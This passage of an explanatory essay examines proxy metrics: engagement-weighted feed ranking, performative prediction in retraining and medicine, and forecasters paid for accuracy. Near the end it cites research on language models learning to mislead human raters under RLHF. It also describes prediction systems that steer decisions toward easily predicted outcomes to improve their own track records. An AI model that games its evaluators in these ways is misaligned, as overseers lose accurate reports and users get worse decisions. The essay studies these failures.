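- **Anthropic:** Its reviewer checks possible bugs before reporting them, and engineers mark fewer than 1% of its findings as incorrect. Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* adds that the share of code changes with substantial review comments rose from 16% to 54%, so this reviewer increased the amount of feedback.

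Some of these companies are collecting better data about why people reject comments. Since August 2026, programmers have been able to give a reason when they close a Copilot comment, according to GitHub (2026). These reasons could help separate wrong comments from ones that a programmer has no time to deal with, much like Singh and colleagues' types of override. But companies can still equate acceptance with value. GitHub's *Copilot code review comment types now in usage metrics API* (2026) recommends comparing how often programmers apply each type of suggestion to see where Copilot "delivers the most value".

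Companies can test an AI code reviewer on past failures instead of relying on how often people accept its comments. The software company Datadog ran OpenAI's Codex reviewer on old code changes linked to incidents. According to OpenAI, Datadog's engineers confirmed that the reviewer's comments would have made a difference in more than 10 cases, about 22% of the incidents they examined. Human reviewers had already approved all of those changes.

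## Recommender systems trained on immediate responses

Some makers of AI code reviewers judge them by how often programmers act on their comments. Social media companies go further and train their systems to predict the user's response. A recommender system, which chooses the posts or videos each person sees, estimates whether that person will click, reply, share or keep watching. It favours the items most likely to get these responses, which platforms call engagement.

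### Turning predictions into a feed

In April 2023, Twitter's system predicted ten kinds of engagement with each tweet. The company has since become X, and its newer code makes about sixty predictions, according to JOPR's *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a blog post that draws on an AI-assisted reading of the code. The system multiplies each predicted probability by a weight and adds up the results:

score = w₁ × P(like) + w₂ × P(reply) + w₃ × P(share) + …

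A like has a weight of 0.5 and a reply has a weight of 5. Unwanted responses have negative weights, such as −234 for reporting a post. The weight for reports is so large partly because reports are rare, which means the probability it multiplies is usually tiny.

Suppose the system has to order two posts for one user, looking only at likes and replies. The probabilities here are invented:

| | Chance of a like | Chance of a reply | Score if the reply weight is 5 | Score if the reply weight is 2 |
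|---|---|---|---|---|
| A friend's holiday photo | 20% | 1% | 0.15 | 0.12 |
| An insulting political post | 4% | 3% | 0.17 | 0.08 |

The insulting post ranks first with a reply weight of 5, and the photo ranks first with a weight of 2, although the predictions about the user are the same. The order switches at a weight of 4.

X also adds 15 to the reply weight for original posts by people the user follows who follow her back. If one of them had posted the photo, its score would rise to 0.30 and it would rank first.

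Twitter's 2023 formula favoured replies much more. A reply counted as much as 27 retweets and a like as much as half a retweet, according to *What Can We Learn From Twitter's Open Source Algorithm*, by NYU's Center for Social Media and Politics. Those weights would put the insulting post ahead by 0.83 to 0.37. The formula did not distinguish between a reply that congratulates a friend and one that insults a stranger.

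### Why platforms rank by engagement

*What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) summarises a workshop where 18 experts, including staff from seven large platforms, compared what they knew about ranking. Platforms typically test a change for one or two weeks before deciding whether to launch it. A large platform collects plenty of clicks and replies in that time, but it cannot find out whether people will still use the service a year later.

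In principle, a platform could choose the weights that keep the most users in the long run, but finding them would take many large, long experiments. Ordinary usage records are a poor substitute, because people who reply a lot might have come back anyway. Other signals are scarce, since surveys reach only a small fraction of users and, on most platforms, no more than a few percent use controls such as muting a topic.

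Engagement is convenient to measure, and ranking by predicted engagement also helps companies that want people to return. When Facebook and Instagram gave some users a mostly chronological feed in 2020, the time they spent fell by 20% on Facebook and 10% on Instagram over three months. Several platforms have run similar tests for longer and found that fewer people kept using the service. These results don't establish whether ranking by engagement gives people what they want.

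### What Twitter's ranking amplified

Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025), in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, studied that question with 806 Twitter users in February 2023. They used a browser extension to collect the first ten tweets in each person's ranked feed, and also gathered the ten newest tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants then answered questions about every tweet, with the two sets mixed in random order. The tweets from followed accounts provide a baseline, since someone might see angry tweets simply because she follows angry people.

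The table shows how the ranked feed differed from the chronological one. The unit is the standard deviation (SD), a measure of how much the answers varied within the chronological feed:

| | Difference in the ranked feed |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed in tweets | +0.47 SD |
| Anger expressed in political tweets | +0.75 SD |
| Hostility towards political opponents | +0.24 SD |
| Readers' feelings about the other political side | −0.17 SD |
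| Wanting to see tweets like these | +0.06 SD |
| Wanting to see political tweets like these | −0.18 SD |

Users slightly preferred the ranked feed overall, but they liked its political tweets less than those in the chronological feed. The ranked feed made readers a little happier as well as angrier.

Milli and colleagues then built a third feed from the same tweets, about twenty per person. They scored each tweet 1 if the user wanted to see more like it, −1 if she did not and 0 if she was indifferent, and kept each user's top ten. This feed was less angry, less partisan and less hostile than Twitter's.

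The improvement came almost entirely from removing tweets by the other political side and attacks on the reader's own side, while attacks on her opponents stayed about as common. A feed that gives people what they ask for may therefore show them less disagreement. A variant that broke ties in favour of tweets without hostility avoided much of this problem. The researchers had only twenty tweets per person to choose from, half of them already selected for engagement, whereas a platform could draw on many more civil tweets from the other side.

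The study took a snapshot of each feed, so it cannot show lasting effects, and its participants were younger and more Democratic than Twitter users in general. But a newer study of X, described by Stanford University (2026), found a similar mismatch. Posts from accounts that people followed reflected the values they said they held, whereas posts the algorithm was more likely to amplify tended to conflict with those values. According to 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds*, this can happen when a user argues with a post that infuriates her and X shows her more posts like it because she replied.

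### When a longer visit does less good

People may spend a long time on a feed they don't value, just as a party guest may empty a bowl of crisps he would rather have left alone. A host who refills the bowl has mistaken what the guest did for what he wanted. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) turns this comparison into a mathematical model.

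In the model, each user has an impulsive side and a considered side. If an item appeals to her impulsive side, she moves straight on to the next one. Otherwise her considered side decides whether to continue. It also decides whether she opens the app at all. The outcome depends on four quantities:

- **v:** the average value of an item to her considered side, until it has had enough.
- **W:** the value of what she could have done with the time instead.
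- **q:** the probability, after each item, that her considered side still wants more.
- **p:** the probability that an item hooks her impulsive side.

On average, her considered side wants 1/(1 − q) items. After that, her impulsive side keeps her there for another p/(1 − p) items, which cost her time and give her nothing. This gives:

items viewed = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

benefit = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

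If the benefit would be negative, she stays away, and both figures are zero. With v = 1.6 and W = 1, different kinds of content produce these results:

| Content | q | p | Items viewed | Benefit to the user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.8 | 0 | 5 | 3 |
| More tempting | 0.8 | 0.5 | 6 | 2 |
| Much more tempting | 0.8 | 0.75 | 8 | 0 |
| Too tempting | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0 | 0 |
| More satisfying | 0.875 | 0 | 8 | 4.8 |

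The platform can measure how many items a user views but not how much she benefits. With two of these feeds, she views eight items per visit, but she gets a benefit of 4.8 from one and none from the other.

If the platform can change only how tempting its content is, engagement always peaks at the level of temptation where the user gets zero benefit from visiting. Until that level is reached, making the content more tempting keeps her longer, but any further increase makes her quit altogether.

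Tempting content can benefit users if it is also more enjoyable. Suppose that v = 1.6 + 0.8p. As p rises from 0 to 0.5, visits lengthen from five items to six and the benefit grows from 3 to 4. If p keeps rising, visits reach about 11.5 items but the benefit falls to zero, so engagement is no longer a good guide to it.

The platform in the model is meant only to make its users happy, so the problem does not depend on advertising or greed. Kleinberg and colleagues assume that users' considered preferences are the ones that count, and that users can foresee how much they will gain from a visit. The model gives no estimate of how many real users are in the harmful range. It suggests that return visits are a better signal than time spent, because opening an app is a more considered choice than scrolling. But a return visit shows only that the user expects some benefit, not how much.

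### From clicks to watch time to surveys at YouTube

Platforms have changed their targets when they found a better signal. In 2012, YouTube stopped maximising clicks alone and began to maximise a combination of clicks and watch time. A misleading title can attract clicks, but viewers soon leave if the video disappoints them. YouTube, the main source for this account, reported that clicks fell at first but that more people kept using the site in the long run.

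Watch time is still an immediate response, and people can watch a video to the end and regret it. So YouTube began asking some viewers what they thought of a video. It trained a model on their answers to predict how everyone else would answer, and uses those predictions in its ranking.

YouTube also reported that watch time was down by 0.5% three weeks after it began ranking "trashy" or tabloid-style videos lower. After three months, watch time had recovered and was higher than in a comparison group that kept the old ranking. A two-week test could easily have led YouTube to abandon a change that worked.

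### Facebook's "meaningful social interactions"

In 2018, Facebook announced that its feed would favour "meaningful social interactions" (MSI), such as conversations between friends and family. Outsiders could then compare the ranking with a stated goal. That year, Facebook's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, publicly acknowledged that people engage more with posts that come close to breaking the rules, "even when they tell us afterwards they don't like the content."

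Leaked internal documents record how the company tested the change. Cunningham and colleagues list several results:

- In a 2018 test, the new ranking raised the number of people who reported the highest level of satisfaction by 0.5%.
- A survey of 100,000 people in 2018 found no difference in general well-being between those with the new ranking and a group that had gone without it for six months.
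- A 2019 document reported little or no statistically significant effect on satisfaction with the feed, its relevance, or whether it showed people who mattered to the user.

By these measures, the change did not clearly achieve its goal or make things worse. Other leaked analyses were less favourable. In 2019, Facebook found that posts with higher predicted engagement were more likely to score as low quality on its own system. In 2020, it found that users were less likely than average to call the posts with the widest reach "good for the world".

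In 2021, Facebook stopped giving political posts extra weight for predicted comments or shares, according to The Wall Street Journal. The company had evidently concluded that these responses were a bad target for ranking political posts, though it kept using them for other posts. Company announcements and leaked documents are both incomplete evidence, because companies choose which results to announce and leakers choose which documents to copy.

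Another Facebook experiment shows most directly how early results can mislead. The company gave a random group of users a feed with fewer of its quality signals, such as those that demote clickbait. A leaked document shows that after a month these users viewed about 0.4% more posts than others. After two years they were less active, according to a book by the journalist Jeff Horwitz. Judging the two feeds by a short test would therefore have hurt the company's own interests, as the bonus based on early defaults did at the British lender.

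### Signals other than engagement

Several platforms at the workshop said that at least one of their models of survey answers predicted whether people would keep using the service. Others did not, and Cunningham and colleagues know of no clear public evidence on this. The evidence for quality scores is better because it includes the YouTube and Facebook experiments above. Most of the paper's contributors work or have worked on ranking, and they say they see unrealised potential in these signals.

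Five of the seven platforms already used surveys about individual posts, which ask, for example, whether a post was worth the user's time. Models that predict the answers can be weak. One platform reported a typical correlation of about 0.2 between predicted and actual answers, where 0 means no relation and 1 means a perfect one. Even so, when Facebook used such predictions to rank political posts in a 15-day test in 2020, views of misinformation fell by 12%.

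Surveys can mislead too. Answers change with the wording, and most people rate a post four or five out of five. A company can also try questions until it finds a harmless-sounding one that justifies hiding posts it already wanted to hide.

Another option is to let users choose what the ranking rewards. *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (2025) describes a tool that lets people weight the values expressed in posts. In experiments with 141 and 250 people, the tool produced feeds that matched users' values and differed substantially from feeds driven by engagement. But few people may bother to use it. An internal Meta document quoted in a lawsuit reported that 0.72% of people hid like counts when they had to turn the setting on, while 35% kept them hidden when that was the default.

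Switching to a chronological feed is a simpler remedy, but it removes useful filters along with engagement predictions. In the 2020 experiments, the switch raised the share of posts from untrustworthy sources by 70% on Facebook and 20% on Instagram.

### What happens when researchers change the feed

Changing a feed often has little effect on what people think. In the 2020 experiments on Facebook and Instagram, researchers detected no change in the political attitudes of users given a chronological feed.

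In a 2023 experiment reported in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (2026), Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues randomly assigned 4,965 American users of X to an algorithmic or a chronological feed for about seven weeks. Switching users from the chronological feed to the algorithmic one raised their engagement by 0.14 standard deviations and shifted their views on policy and current events by 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction. Switching users from the algorithmic feed to the chronological one did not shift their views back.

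The algorithm had led people to follow conservative activists, and they kept following those activists after it was turned off. An experiment that only turns an algorithm off can therefore miss an effect that has already happened. Turning the algorithm on or off did not change affective polarisation, how much more warmly people feel about their own party than the other one.

Changing how many posts of a particular kind people see has had more effect on polarisation. In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) used a language model to find posts on X that expressed hostility to the other party or support for undemocratic practices. In a ten-day experiment with 1,256 people, they moved these posts down some participants' feeds and added more of them to others'. Participants who saw fewer of these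 posts became 2.1 degrees warmer towards the other party on a 100-degree scale, and those who saw more became 2.5 degrees colder.

The effect on the platform is less clear. Piccardi and colleagues found no significant change in time spent, likes or reposts, and hostile political posts got no more engagement than moderate ones. But according to ScienceBlog's report on the version published in *Science* in 2025, people shown fewer hostile posts spent somewhat less time on X and liked fewer posts overall, though they engaged with the posts they saw at a slightly higher rate.

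A larger experiment, *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026), tested whether such effects last. It assigned 9,386 people on Facebook, Reddit and X to their normal feeds or to one of five alternatives for six months around the 2024 US election. Some alternatives promoted constructive posts, and another added news from reliable sources. On average, the five alternatives narrowed the gap between people's feelings about the two parties by about 1.5 degrees on a 100-degree scale.

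The new feeds did not always cost the platforms users' time:

| | Change in time spent per day |
|---|---|
| Facebook | −0.37 minutes |
| Reddit | −0.20 minutes |
| X | +0.32 minutes |

X's own ranking evidently did not maximise the time these users spent on the platform, so at least one platform could have reduced polarisation without losing their attention. But participants also reported slightly worse experiences with the new feeds, and their well-being did not change. The experiment covered only desktop computers, while most people use social media on their phones. It also could not show how people who write posts would respond if a platform changed the ranking for everyone.

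### Published code and a jury's verdict

Outsiders can now examine one large platform's ranking code. X released new code in January 2026, and its owner, Elon Musk, promised an update every four weeks, according to PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops*. X released more code in its May 2026 update. The code shows which responses X rewards, but researchers still need experiments to learn how the ranking affects users.

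A Los Angeles jury found that Meta had designed its platforms to hook young users without concern for their well-being, according to the Associated Press' *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame* (2026). The case concerned a young woman who said she had become addicted to social media as a child. Law360's *Meta, YouTube Lose Bid To Void $6M Addiction Verdict* reports that the judge refused to overturn the $6 million verdict against Meta and YouTube's owner, Google. The verdict is about the platforms' design and the harm to one person, so it does not establish how much of that harm came from ranking by engagement. Meta appealed in July 2026 and YouTube a few days later, according to ABC News' *YouTube joins Meta in appealing jury verdict over users' social media addiction* (2026).

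## When a prediction changes the outcome it is scored on

When a platform ranks a video first because its system predicts the video will be popular, the ranking brings the video more views and so helps make the prediction true. If the platform retrains the system on those views, the system learns partly from the effects of its own predictions. The same can happen whenever an organisation acts on a model's flags and trains the next model on the results. The gap between the system and its stated goal could then grow with each round of training, level off, or shrink.

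Researchers call prediction performative when the deployed model changes the data it is later judged or trained on. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a bank that judges an applicant risky and charges her a higher interest rate, which makes her more likely to default.

*When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025) contrasts two kinds of hospital model. If a model predicts that a patient will soon be back in hospital, staff may arrange follow-up care that keeps her well, which makes the prediction self-negating. A prediction that a patient will die can be self-fulfilling, because doctors may respond by withdrawing life-saving treatment.

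### Retraining until nothing changes

Let θ stand for a model's settings and D(θ) for the data that result from deploying it. ℓ(z; θ) is the model's error on a case z. Each round of retraining looks for the settings with the smallest average error on the data that the previous model produced:

θₜ₊₁ = the θ that minimises E[ℓ(Z; θ)], with Z drawn from D(θₜ).

A model is at a stable point if retraining it on the data it produces gives back the same model. Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining reaches a single stable point if

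ε < γ / L.

- **ε** is how sensitive the data are to the model. If the settings change by a distance of 1, the distribution of the data moves by at most ε.
- **γ** is the minimum curvature of the error function. When it is high, the error rises steeply on either side of the best settings, so the data determine the model firmly.
- **L** is how quickly the slope of the error function can change as the settings or the data change.

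Retraining converges to a stable point if people's reactions to the model are weak compared with how firmly the data determine the model. Each round multiplies the distance to that point by at most εL/γ. If εL/γ is 0.4, at most about 1% of the original distance remains after five rounds.

When a prediction changes the outcome it is scored on, retraining may never settle on a stable model. Suppose a navigation app predicts either a jam or a clear road. When it predicts a jam, drivers stay away and the road is clear. When it predicts a clear road, they all take the road and it jams. A model retrained on the latest traffic would switch between the two predictions forever.

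A stable prediction also may not have the smallest possible error. In a version of one of Perdomo and colleagues' examples, an event has a 60% chance of happening if the model predicts 50%, and the chance rises by 0.2 percentage points for every point the model adds to its prediction. The stable prediction is 62.5%, because the event then happens 62.5% of the time. But a model that predicts 66.7% has a slightly smaller average squared error (0.2333 instead of 0.2344), although the event happens only 63.3% of the time. The higher prediction moves the event's probability further from 50%, which makes the outcome easier to predict.

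Scoring a model on its accuracy after deployment can therefore favour models that make people more predictable. Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2026), in *Dissecting Performative Prediction*, point out that a stable model is much easier to recognise than the one with the smallest error. Developers can check stability by retraining a single model, but they would have to know how people would react to every possible model to find the one with the smallest error. Neither stability nor low error shows whether the outcomes are good for anyone.

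### Cases that respond strongly to a flag

Moritz Hardt, who worked on the 2020 paper, has since studied what retraining settles on. Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, assumes that if h(x) is the deployed prediction for cases with data x, their average label will be

s(x) + β(x)h(x).

Here s(x) is the stable signal, the part of the label that does not depend on the model, and β(x) is how strongly the prediction affects the label. A model trained to minimise squared error predicts the average label for each kind of case. If the current prediction is fₜ(x), the next one is therefore

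fₜ₊₁(x) = s(x) + β(x)fₜ(x).

At a stable point f(x), the prediction no longer changes, so f(x) = s(x) + β(x)f(x), which gives

f(x) = s(x) / (1 − β(x)).

Subtracting the stable point from both sides of the update shows that each round multiplies the gap by β(x). The gap shrinks toward zero if β(x) is between −1 and 1.

Suppose a hospital's label is 1 if staff record a diagnosis within a day. One group of patients may have a familiar infection, for which there is a quick standard test. Without a flag, staff record a diagnosis for 10% of them (s = 0.1), but a flag prompts the test and often a diagnosis (β = 0.8). Another group may have an unusual illness. Staff diagnose 30% of them without a flag (s = 0.3), but a flag adds little because there is no quick way to confirm the illness (β = 0.2). If the hospital starts with predictions of zero and keeps retraining, the predictions are:

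| Round of retraining | Familiar infection | Unusual illness |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.100 | 0.300 |
| 2 | 0.180 | 0.360 |
| 3 | 0.244 | 0.372 |
| 6 | 0.369 | 0.375 |
| 7 | 0.395 | 0.375 |
| 10 | 0.446 | 0.375 |
| Eventually | 0.500 | 0.375 |

From the seventh round on, the familiar infection ranks first, although its underlying signal is a third as strong. An accuracy check would not reveal a problem, because once the model predicts 0.5, staff record a diagnosis for half of those patients.

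Retraining alone can therefore favour cases that are convenient to act on, even if nobody chose a convenient target or tuned the system for acceptance. A higher β for easily confirmed cases is enough to cause this. Whether it is harmful depends on the extra diagnoses. If the flags lead staff to find serious infections they would have missed, those patients are also useful to flag. If the quick test mostly picks up mild infections that would have cleared up on their own, the system has drifted. The labels alone don't distinguish between these two situations.

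If a flag prevents the recorded outcome, β is negative. Suppose 60% of one group of patients would deteriorate without a flag, and treatment works well for them (s = 0.6, β = −0.5). Another group has a 45% risk that nobody can reduce (s = 0.45, β = 0). The predictions settle at 0.40 and 0.45, so the model ranks patients whom treatment cannot help above those it can. This drift occurs because the model treats successful prevention as low risk, not because of convenience.

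If β is exactly 1, there is no stable point, and the prediction rises by s each round. A probability cannot exceed 1, so for yes-or-no labels the formula is at best an approximation. Hardt shows that retraining follows the same pattern if the formula describes the log-odds of the outcome, which have no upper limit.

### When retraining recovers the right order

Hardt's own conclusion is more hopeful. If β is the same for every case and below 1, retraining multiplies every signal by the same factor, 1/(1 − β), so the signals stay in the correct order. If β were 0.5 for both groups in the table, the predictions would settle at 0.2 and 0.6, and the unusual illness would stay first.

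In his example, clicks depend 90% on where a platform displays an item and 10% on the item's quality. The stable point is then 0.1 × quality / (1 − 0.9), which equals the quality. But each retraining removes only a tenth of the remaining error, so it takes 22 retrainings to remove 90% of the initial error. That takes about three weeks if the system retrains daily and 22 years if it retrains annually.

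Retraining can cope with even stronger feedback if developers add regularisation, a penalty on large predictions that they normally use to stop a model from fitting noise. With a penalty of strength δ, the predictions settle at

s(x) / (1 + δ − β(x)),

as long as β(x) is between −(1 + δ) and 1 + δ. With a uniform β of 3 and a penalty of 6, every prediction ends up at a quarter of its signal. The numbers are too low, but the order is right.

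The formula implies that a penalty can also help when β varies. In the hospital example, any δ above 0.1 keeps the unusual illness ranked first. With δ = 1, the predictions settle at about 0.08 for the familiar infection and 0.17 for the unusual illness. But staff would then diagnose the infection in about 17% of the first group and the unusual illness in about 33% of the second, about twice the predicted rates. A hospital that chose models by their accuracy would probably reject this one, although its ranking is better.

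Developers can also estimate the feedback from past versions of a model. The first three predictions for the familiar infection are 0.1, 0.18 and 0.244. They rise by 0.08 and then by 0.064, and dividing the second rise by the first gives β, 0.8. Subtracting 0.8 × 0.1 from 0.18 gives the signal, 0.1. This method requires plenty of data and a period in which nothing else changes. Hardt finds that it fails if the signal or the feedback shifts between rounds.

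These results also require a stable signal. In the urn model of policing, no part of the data on crimes discovered by officers was independent of the patrols, which is why adding residents' reports helped so much. The formula also assumes that every kind of case keeps producing labels, but alerts that a system always hides don't.

Even when all of this holds, the stable signal predicts the recorded label rather than the stated goal. Hardt suggests that the signal behind watch time might be a video's quality, but a lurid title can attract viewers wherever the video appears, so it would be part of the signal too. In the health-cost algorithm, the lower spending on Black patients came partly from unequal access to care. Retraining could remove distortions caused by the algorithm's own flags, but it would preserve the one caused by unequal access.

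### Accurate predictions that harm patients

A self-fulfilling prediction can do harm without any retraining. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2023) describes a hypothetical medical centre that gives radiotherapy to people with end-stage cancer. Because the treatment has side effects, the centre decides to reserve it for patients who are likely to live longest. It trains a model on past records to predict who will survive for six months. The model correctly learns that people with fast-growing tumours die sooner, so the centre stops treating them. But these are the patients who benefit from radiotherapy, because fast-growing tumours respond to it better than slow-growing ones.

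Suppose there are 100 patients of each kind, with these invented survival rates:

| Tumour | Survive if treated | Survive if untreated | Survivors when everyone was treated | Survivors under the new policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow-growing | 60% | 60% | 60 | 60 |
| Fast-growing | 40% | 20% | 40 | 20 |

The policy causes 20 deaths within six months. Yet the model looks more accurate, with its AUROC rising from 0.60 to 0.71, because the patients it predicted would do badly now do even worse.

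At first, the problem would show up as poor calibration, meaning that predicted risks don't match observed ones. The model predicts that 40% of patients with fast-growing tumours will survive, but only 20% do. If the centre treats this as an ordinary loss of accuracy and retrains the model, the new model will predict 20%. The centre still won't treat these patients, so 20% of them will survive and the new model will look well calibrated from then on, even though patients are dying unnecessarily.

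Van Amsterdam and colleagues also prove that a model which is well calibrated both before and after deployment is useless for treatment decisions. If its prediction for a group matches the survival rate at both times, that rate has not changed, so either the group's treatment stayed the same or the new treatment did not affect survival. A useful model should therefore become less well calibrated when doctors start to act on it.

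A change in AUROC is harder to interpret. They work out what a rise means in a simple setting, where the model uses one yes-or-no feature and doctors previously treated either everyone or no one:

| New policy | Doctors used to treat everyone | Doctors used to treat no one |
|---|---|---|
| Treat only patients likely to do badly | Beneficial | Harmful |
| Treat only patients likely to do well | Harmful | Beneficial |

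A model's AUROC can fall because the model is helping patients. If doctors start giving a heart drug to the patients it flags as high-risk and the drug works, for instance, those patients' outcomes come to resemble those of low-risk patients, and the AUROC drops. A hospital that judged the model by its accuracy might then withdraw it even though it was saving lives.

The example shows how harm could happen but isn't evidence that it has. Doctors do use predictions in this way, though: some scores for small cell lung cancer are meant to spare patients with a poor outlook from treatment that would probably be futile. In simulations, van Amsterdam and colleagues also found harmful self-fulfilling models without assuming extreme treatment effects. Their proofs don't yet cover models with many inputs, or hospitals where past treatment varied from patient to patient.

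Pressure for actionable predictions can make this mistake more likely, because the centre can immediately use a survival estimate to decide whom to treat, while finding out who benefits from treatment takes much longer.

Some errors of this kind are easier to notice than others. *Prediction, Performativity, and Potential Outcomes*, by Zezulka and Genin, compares two real datasets. In the first, a model predicted that pneumonia patients with asthma had a low risk of dying, because earlier patients with asthma had done well after doctors sent them straight to intensive care. If doctors had used the model to send low-risk patients home, more people with asthma would have died, and the deaths would have exposed the mistake.

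The second set covers jobseekers in Switzerland. Those at high risk of long-term unemployment were less likely to get a place on the most effective training programmes, although they stood to gain the most. If an employment service decided that these high-risk jobseekers were beyond help and gave the places to others, the high-risk jobseekers would stay unemployed, as predicted, and the service could easily conclude that nothing would have helped them.

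Zezulka and Genin recommend predicting what would happen to each person under each available action. Van Amsterdam and colleagues similarly favour estimating the effect of treatment, and would use a randomised trial to test whether a model helps patients.

### A forecaster who gains from bad advice

The models discussed so far learn from whatever data arrive, but a forecaster paid for accuracy has a reason to influence which data arrive.

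Suppose a company asks a consultant for the chance that each of two projects, A and B, will succeed. It then carries out the project with the higher estimate. If she estimated that project's chance at p, she earns

1 − (y − p)²,

where y is 1 if the project succeeds and 0 if it fails. If the company scored her on a single project that it was going to carry out anyway, honesty would be her best policy. Her average score for an honest estimate would be 1 − p(1 − p).

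The consultant knows that project A has a 60% chance of success and project B has a 10% chance. If she gives honest estimates, her average score is 0.76 if the company chooses A and 0.91 if it chooses B, because near-certain failure is easier to predict. To get the higher score, she says A has a 5% chance and B has a 10% chance. The company chooses B, so its project has a 10% chance of success instead of 60%. Nobody tests her false estimate for A, and her record looks excellent because projects like B do succeed 10% of the time.

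Oesterheld and Conitzer's *Decision Scoring Rules* gives a more extreme example. The best action leads to one of several equally likely outcomes, while a bad action always leads to the same bad outcome. If the best action has four possible outcomes, an honest forecaster graded with a standard accuracy score scores 0.25 on average for recommending it and 1 for recommending the bad action.

This incentive can arise if developers train a system on the scores it gets in use, or if they try several models and keep the one with the best record. Ordinary training on a fixed set of labels does not create it. The model doesn't have to plan anything, because one that happens to underrate promising but uncertain options will steer people to the predictable ones and get a better record. These results are mathematical and don't show how often this happens in practice.

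In 2010, Abraham Othman and Tuomas Sandholm proved that the same problem affects every symmetric scoring rule when the decision maker always chooses the most promising action. A symmetric rule treats success and failure interchangeably, so an honest estimate of 10% scores as well on average as an honest estimate of 90%. If the rule also makes honesty the best policy for a single forecast, honest estimates score higher on average the further they are from 50%, so forecasting a nearly certain failure scores better than forecasting a fairly likely success.

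Letting several experts correct one another's forecasts does not necessarily help. In *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making*, Chen, Kash and colleagues (2014) imagine a company choosing between solar and wind energy. The company pays each expert for improving on the previous forecast. When the last expert's turn comes, the forecast gives solar a two-in-three chance of making a profit and wind a two-in-five chance. She agrees about wind but knows that solar has only a one-in-three chance. If she says so, the company chooses wind, and she earns nothing because she did not improve the forecast for wind. If she also claims that wind is hopeless, the company chooses solar, and she gets paid for correcting the solar forecast.

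### Honesty through random choices

Chen and colleagues show how to restore the forecaster's honesty about every action. The decision maker must give each action some chance of being chosen, then divide the forecaster's score by the chance that the chosen action had. They compare this to a teaching assistant who has time to mark only one question on each exam. Students will neglect any question he is unlikely to mark, unless it counts for correspondingly more when he does.

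Suppose the company chooses the project with the higher estimate 90% of the time and the other one 10% of the time. If the consultant is honest, her average score is

0.9 × (0.76 / 0.9) + 0.1 × (0.91 / 0.1) = 1.67.

The chances cancel out, so her average score is the same as if the company had carried out and scored both projects. She gains nothing by changing which project the company prefers. If she puts A's chance at 5%, her average score falls to about 1.37, because the company sometimes carries out A anyway and discovers her error.

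The drawback is that the company sometimes chooses the worse project on purpose. With a 10% chance of choosing B, its success rate falls from 60% to 55%. With a 1% chance, the rate falls by only half a percentage point, but the company must multiply the score by 100 whenever it chooses B. The consultant's pay would then depend heavily on luck, and the company would need many decisions to learn much about projects like B. The chance can be as small as the company likes, but Chen and colleagues prove that it must be above zero for every forecaster in such a market to be honest about every action.

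How much harm random choice does depends on the decision. The IRS can audit a few taxpayers at random without doing much harm. When Monedo lent at random, two-thirds of the loans went bad. A hospital that chose treatments at random would sometimes have to give a patient the one it believed was worse, which would usually be unacceptable.

### Honesty through a share in the result

A decision maker who needs only a good recommendation can avoid random choices. Oesterheld and Conitzer prove that the scoring rules that work are those that in effect give or sell the forecaster shares in the project. One such rule pays

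p × y − p²/2.

This amounts to letting the consultant buy p shares that each pay 1 if the project succeeds, at a price that rises with every share she buys. She buys until the price of another share equals the project's chance of success, so her purchase reveals what she believes. If she is honest, the company chooses A and she earns 0.18 on average, whereas she can earn at most 0.005 by steering the company to B.

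Under this remedy, the company learns the value of the recommended project but gets no reliable estimate for the one it rejects. It also can't reward the forecaster for predicting other details, such as how widely the results might vary, without giving her a reason to recommend projects whose results are easy to predict. And shares align her interests only with whatever the company counts as success, so if y records a proxy, she will recommend the project that does best on the proxy.

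Competition between forecasters can also help if the company designs the scoring for this purpose. In *Joint Scoring Rules* (2024), two or more forecasters receive scores that always add up to zero, and the company judges each project by the most favourable forecast for it. An easily predicted project raises everyone's accuracy, so no forecaster gains on the others by steering the company towards it. If one forecaster understates the best project's prospects, another can gain by giving an honest estimate. The paper proves that the company always chooses the best project once no forecaster can do better by changing their forecast. This assumes that the forecasters compete. If they all shared the same mistaken belief about a project the company never tried, nothing would correct it.

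*Beyond Self-Resolution* (2026) treats most of these remedies as different ways to obtain a label that the forecaster's advice cannot distort. Sometimes it is simpler to score the forecast on something that was settled before anyone acted. For example, a hospital could take a blood sample when its system raises an alert and later check the alert against the result. Treatment could not change that label, but the sample would show only whether the patient was ill at that moment, not whether the alert helped her.

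## Choosing training signals for language models

Developers of language models want answers that are correct, helpful and safe, but no database records those qualities, so they also have to choose a measurable stand-in. A model like the one behind ChatGPT first learns to predict the next word in a huge body of text, and then learns from examples of good answers. Later, in a stage called reinforcement learning, it writes answers to many prompts, a reward signal scores each answer, and training makes high-scoring kinds of answer more likely.

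### Where the score comes from

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, distinguish three versions of the score. R\* is what the developers want, such as correctness as judged by several experts with no time limit. R^human is the judgment of one person with little time. R^train is an automatic imitation of that judgment, and is the only one of the three practical enough to score every answer during training.

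R^train often comes from a reward model. People see two answers to the same prompt and pick the better one. The developers then train a model to give each answer a score r, so that

P(people prefer a to b) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(a) − r(b)))).

If answer a scores 2 and answer b scores 1, the reward model predicts that people will choose answer a over answer b 73% of the time. It can score millions of answers that nobody has read. This whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

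The usual signals are all convenient, and each omits something:

| Signal | Why developers use it | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Quick comparisons of two answers | Each takes a few minutes | Errors that take longer to find |
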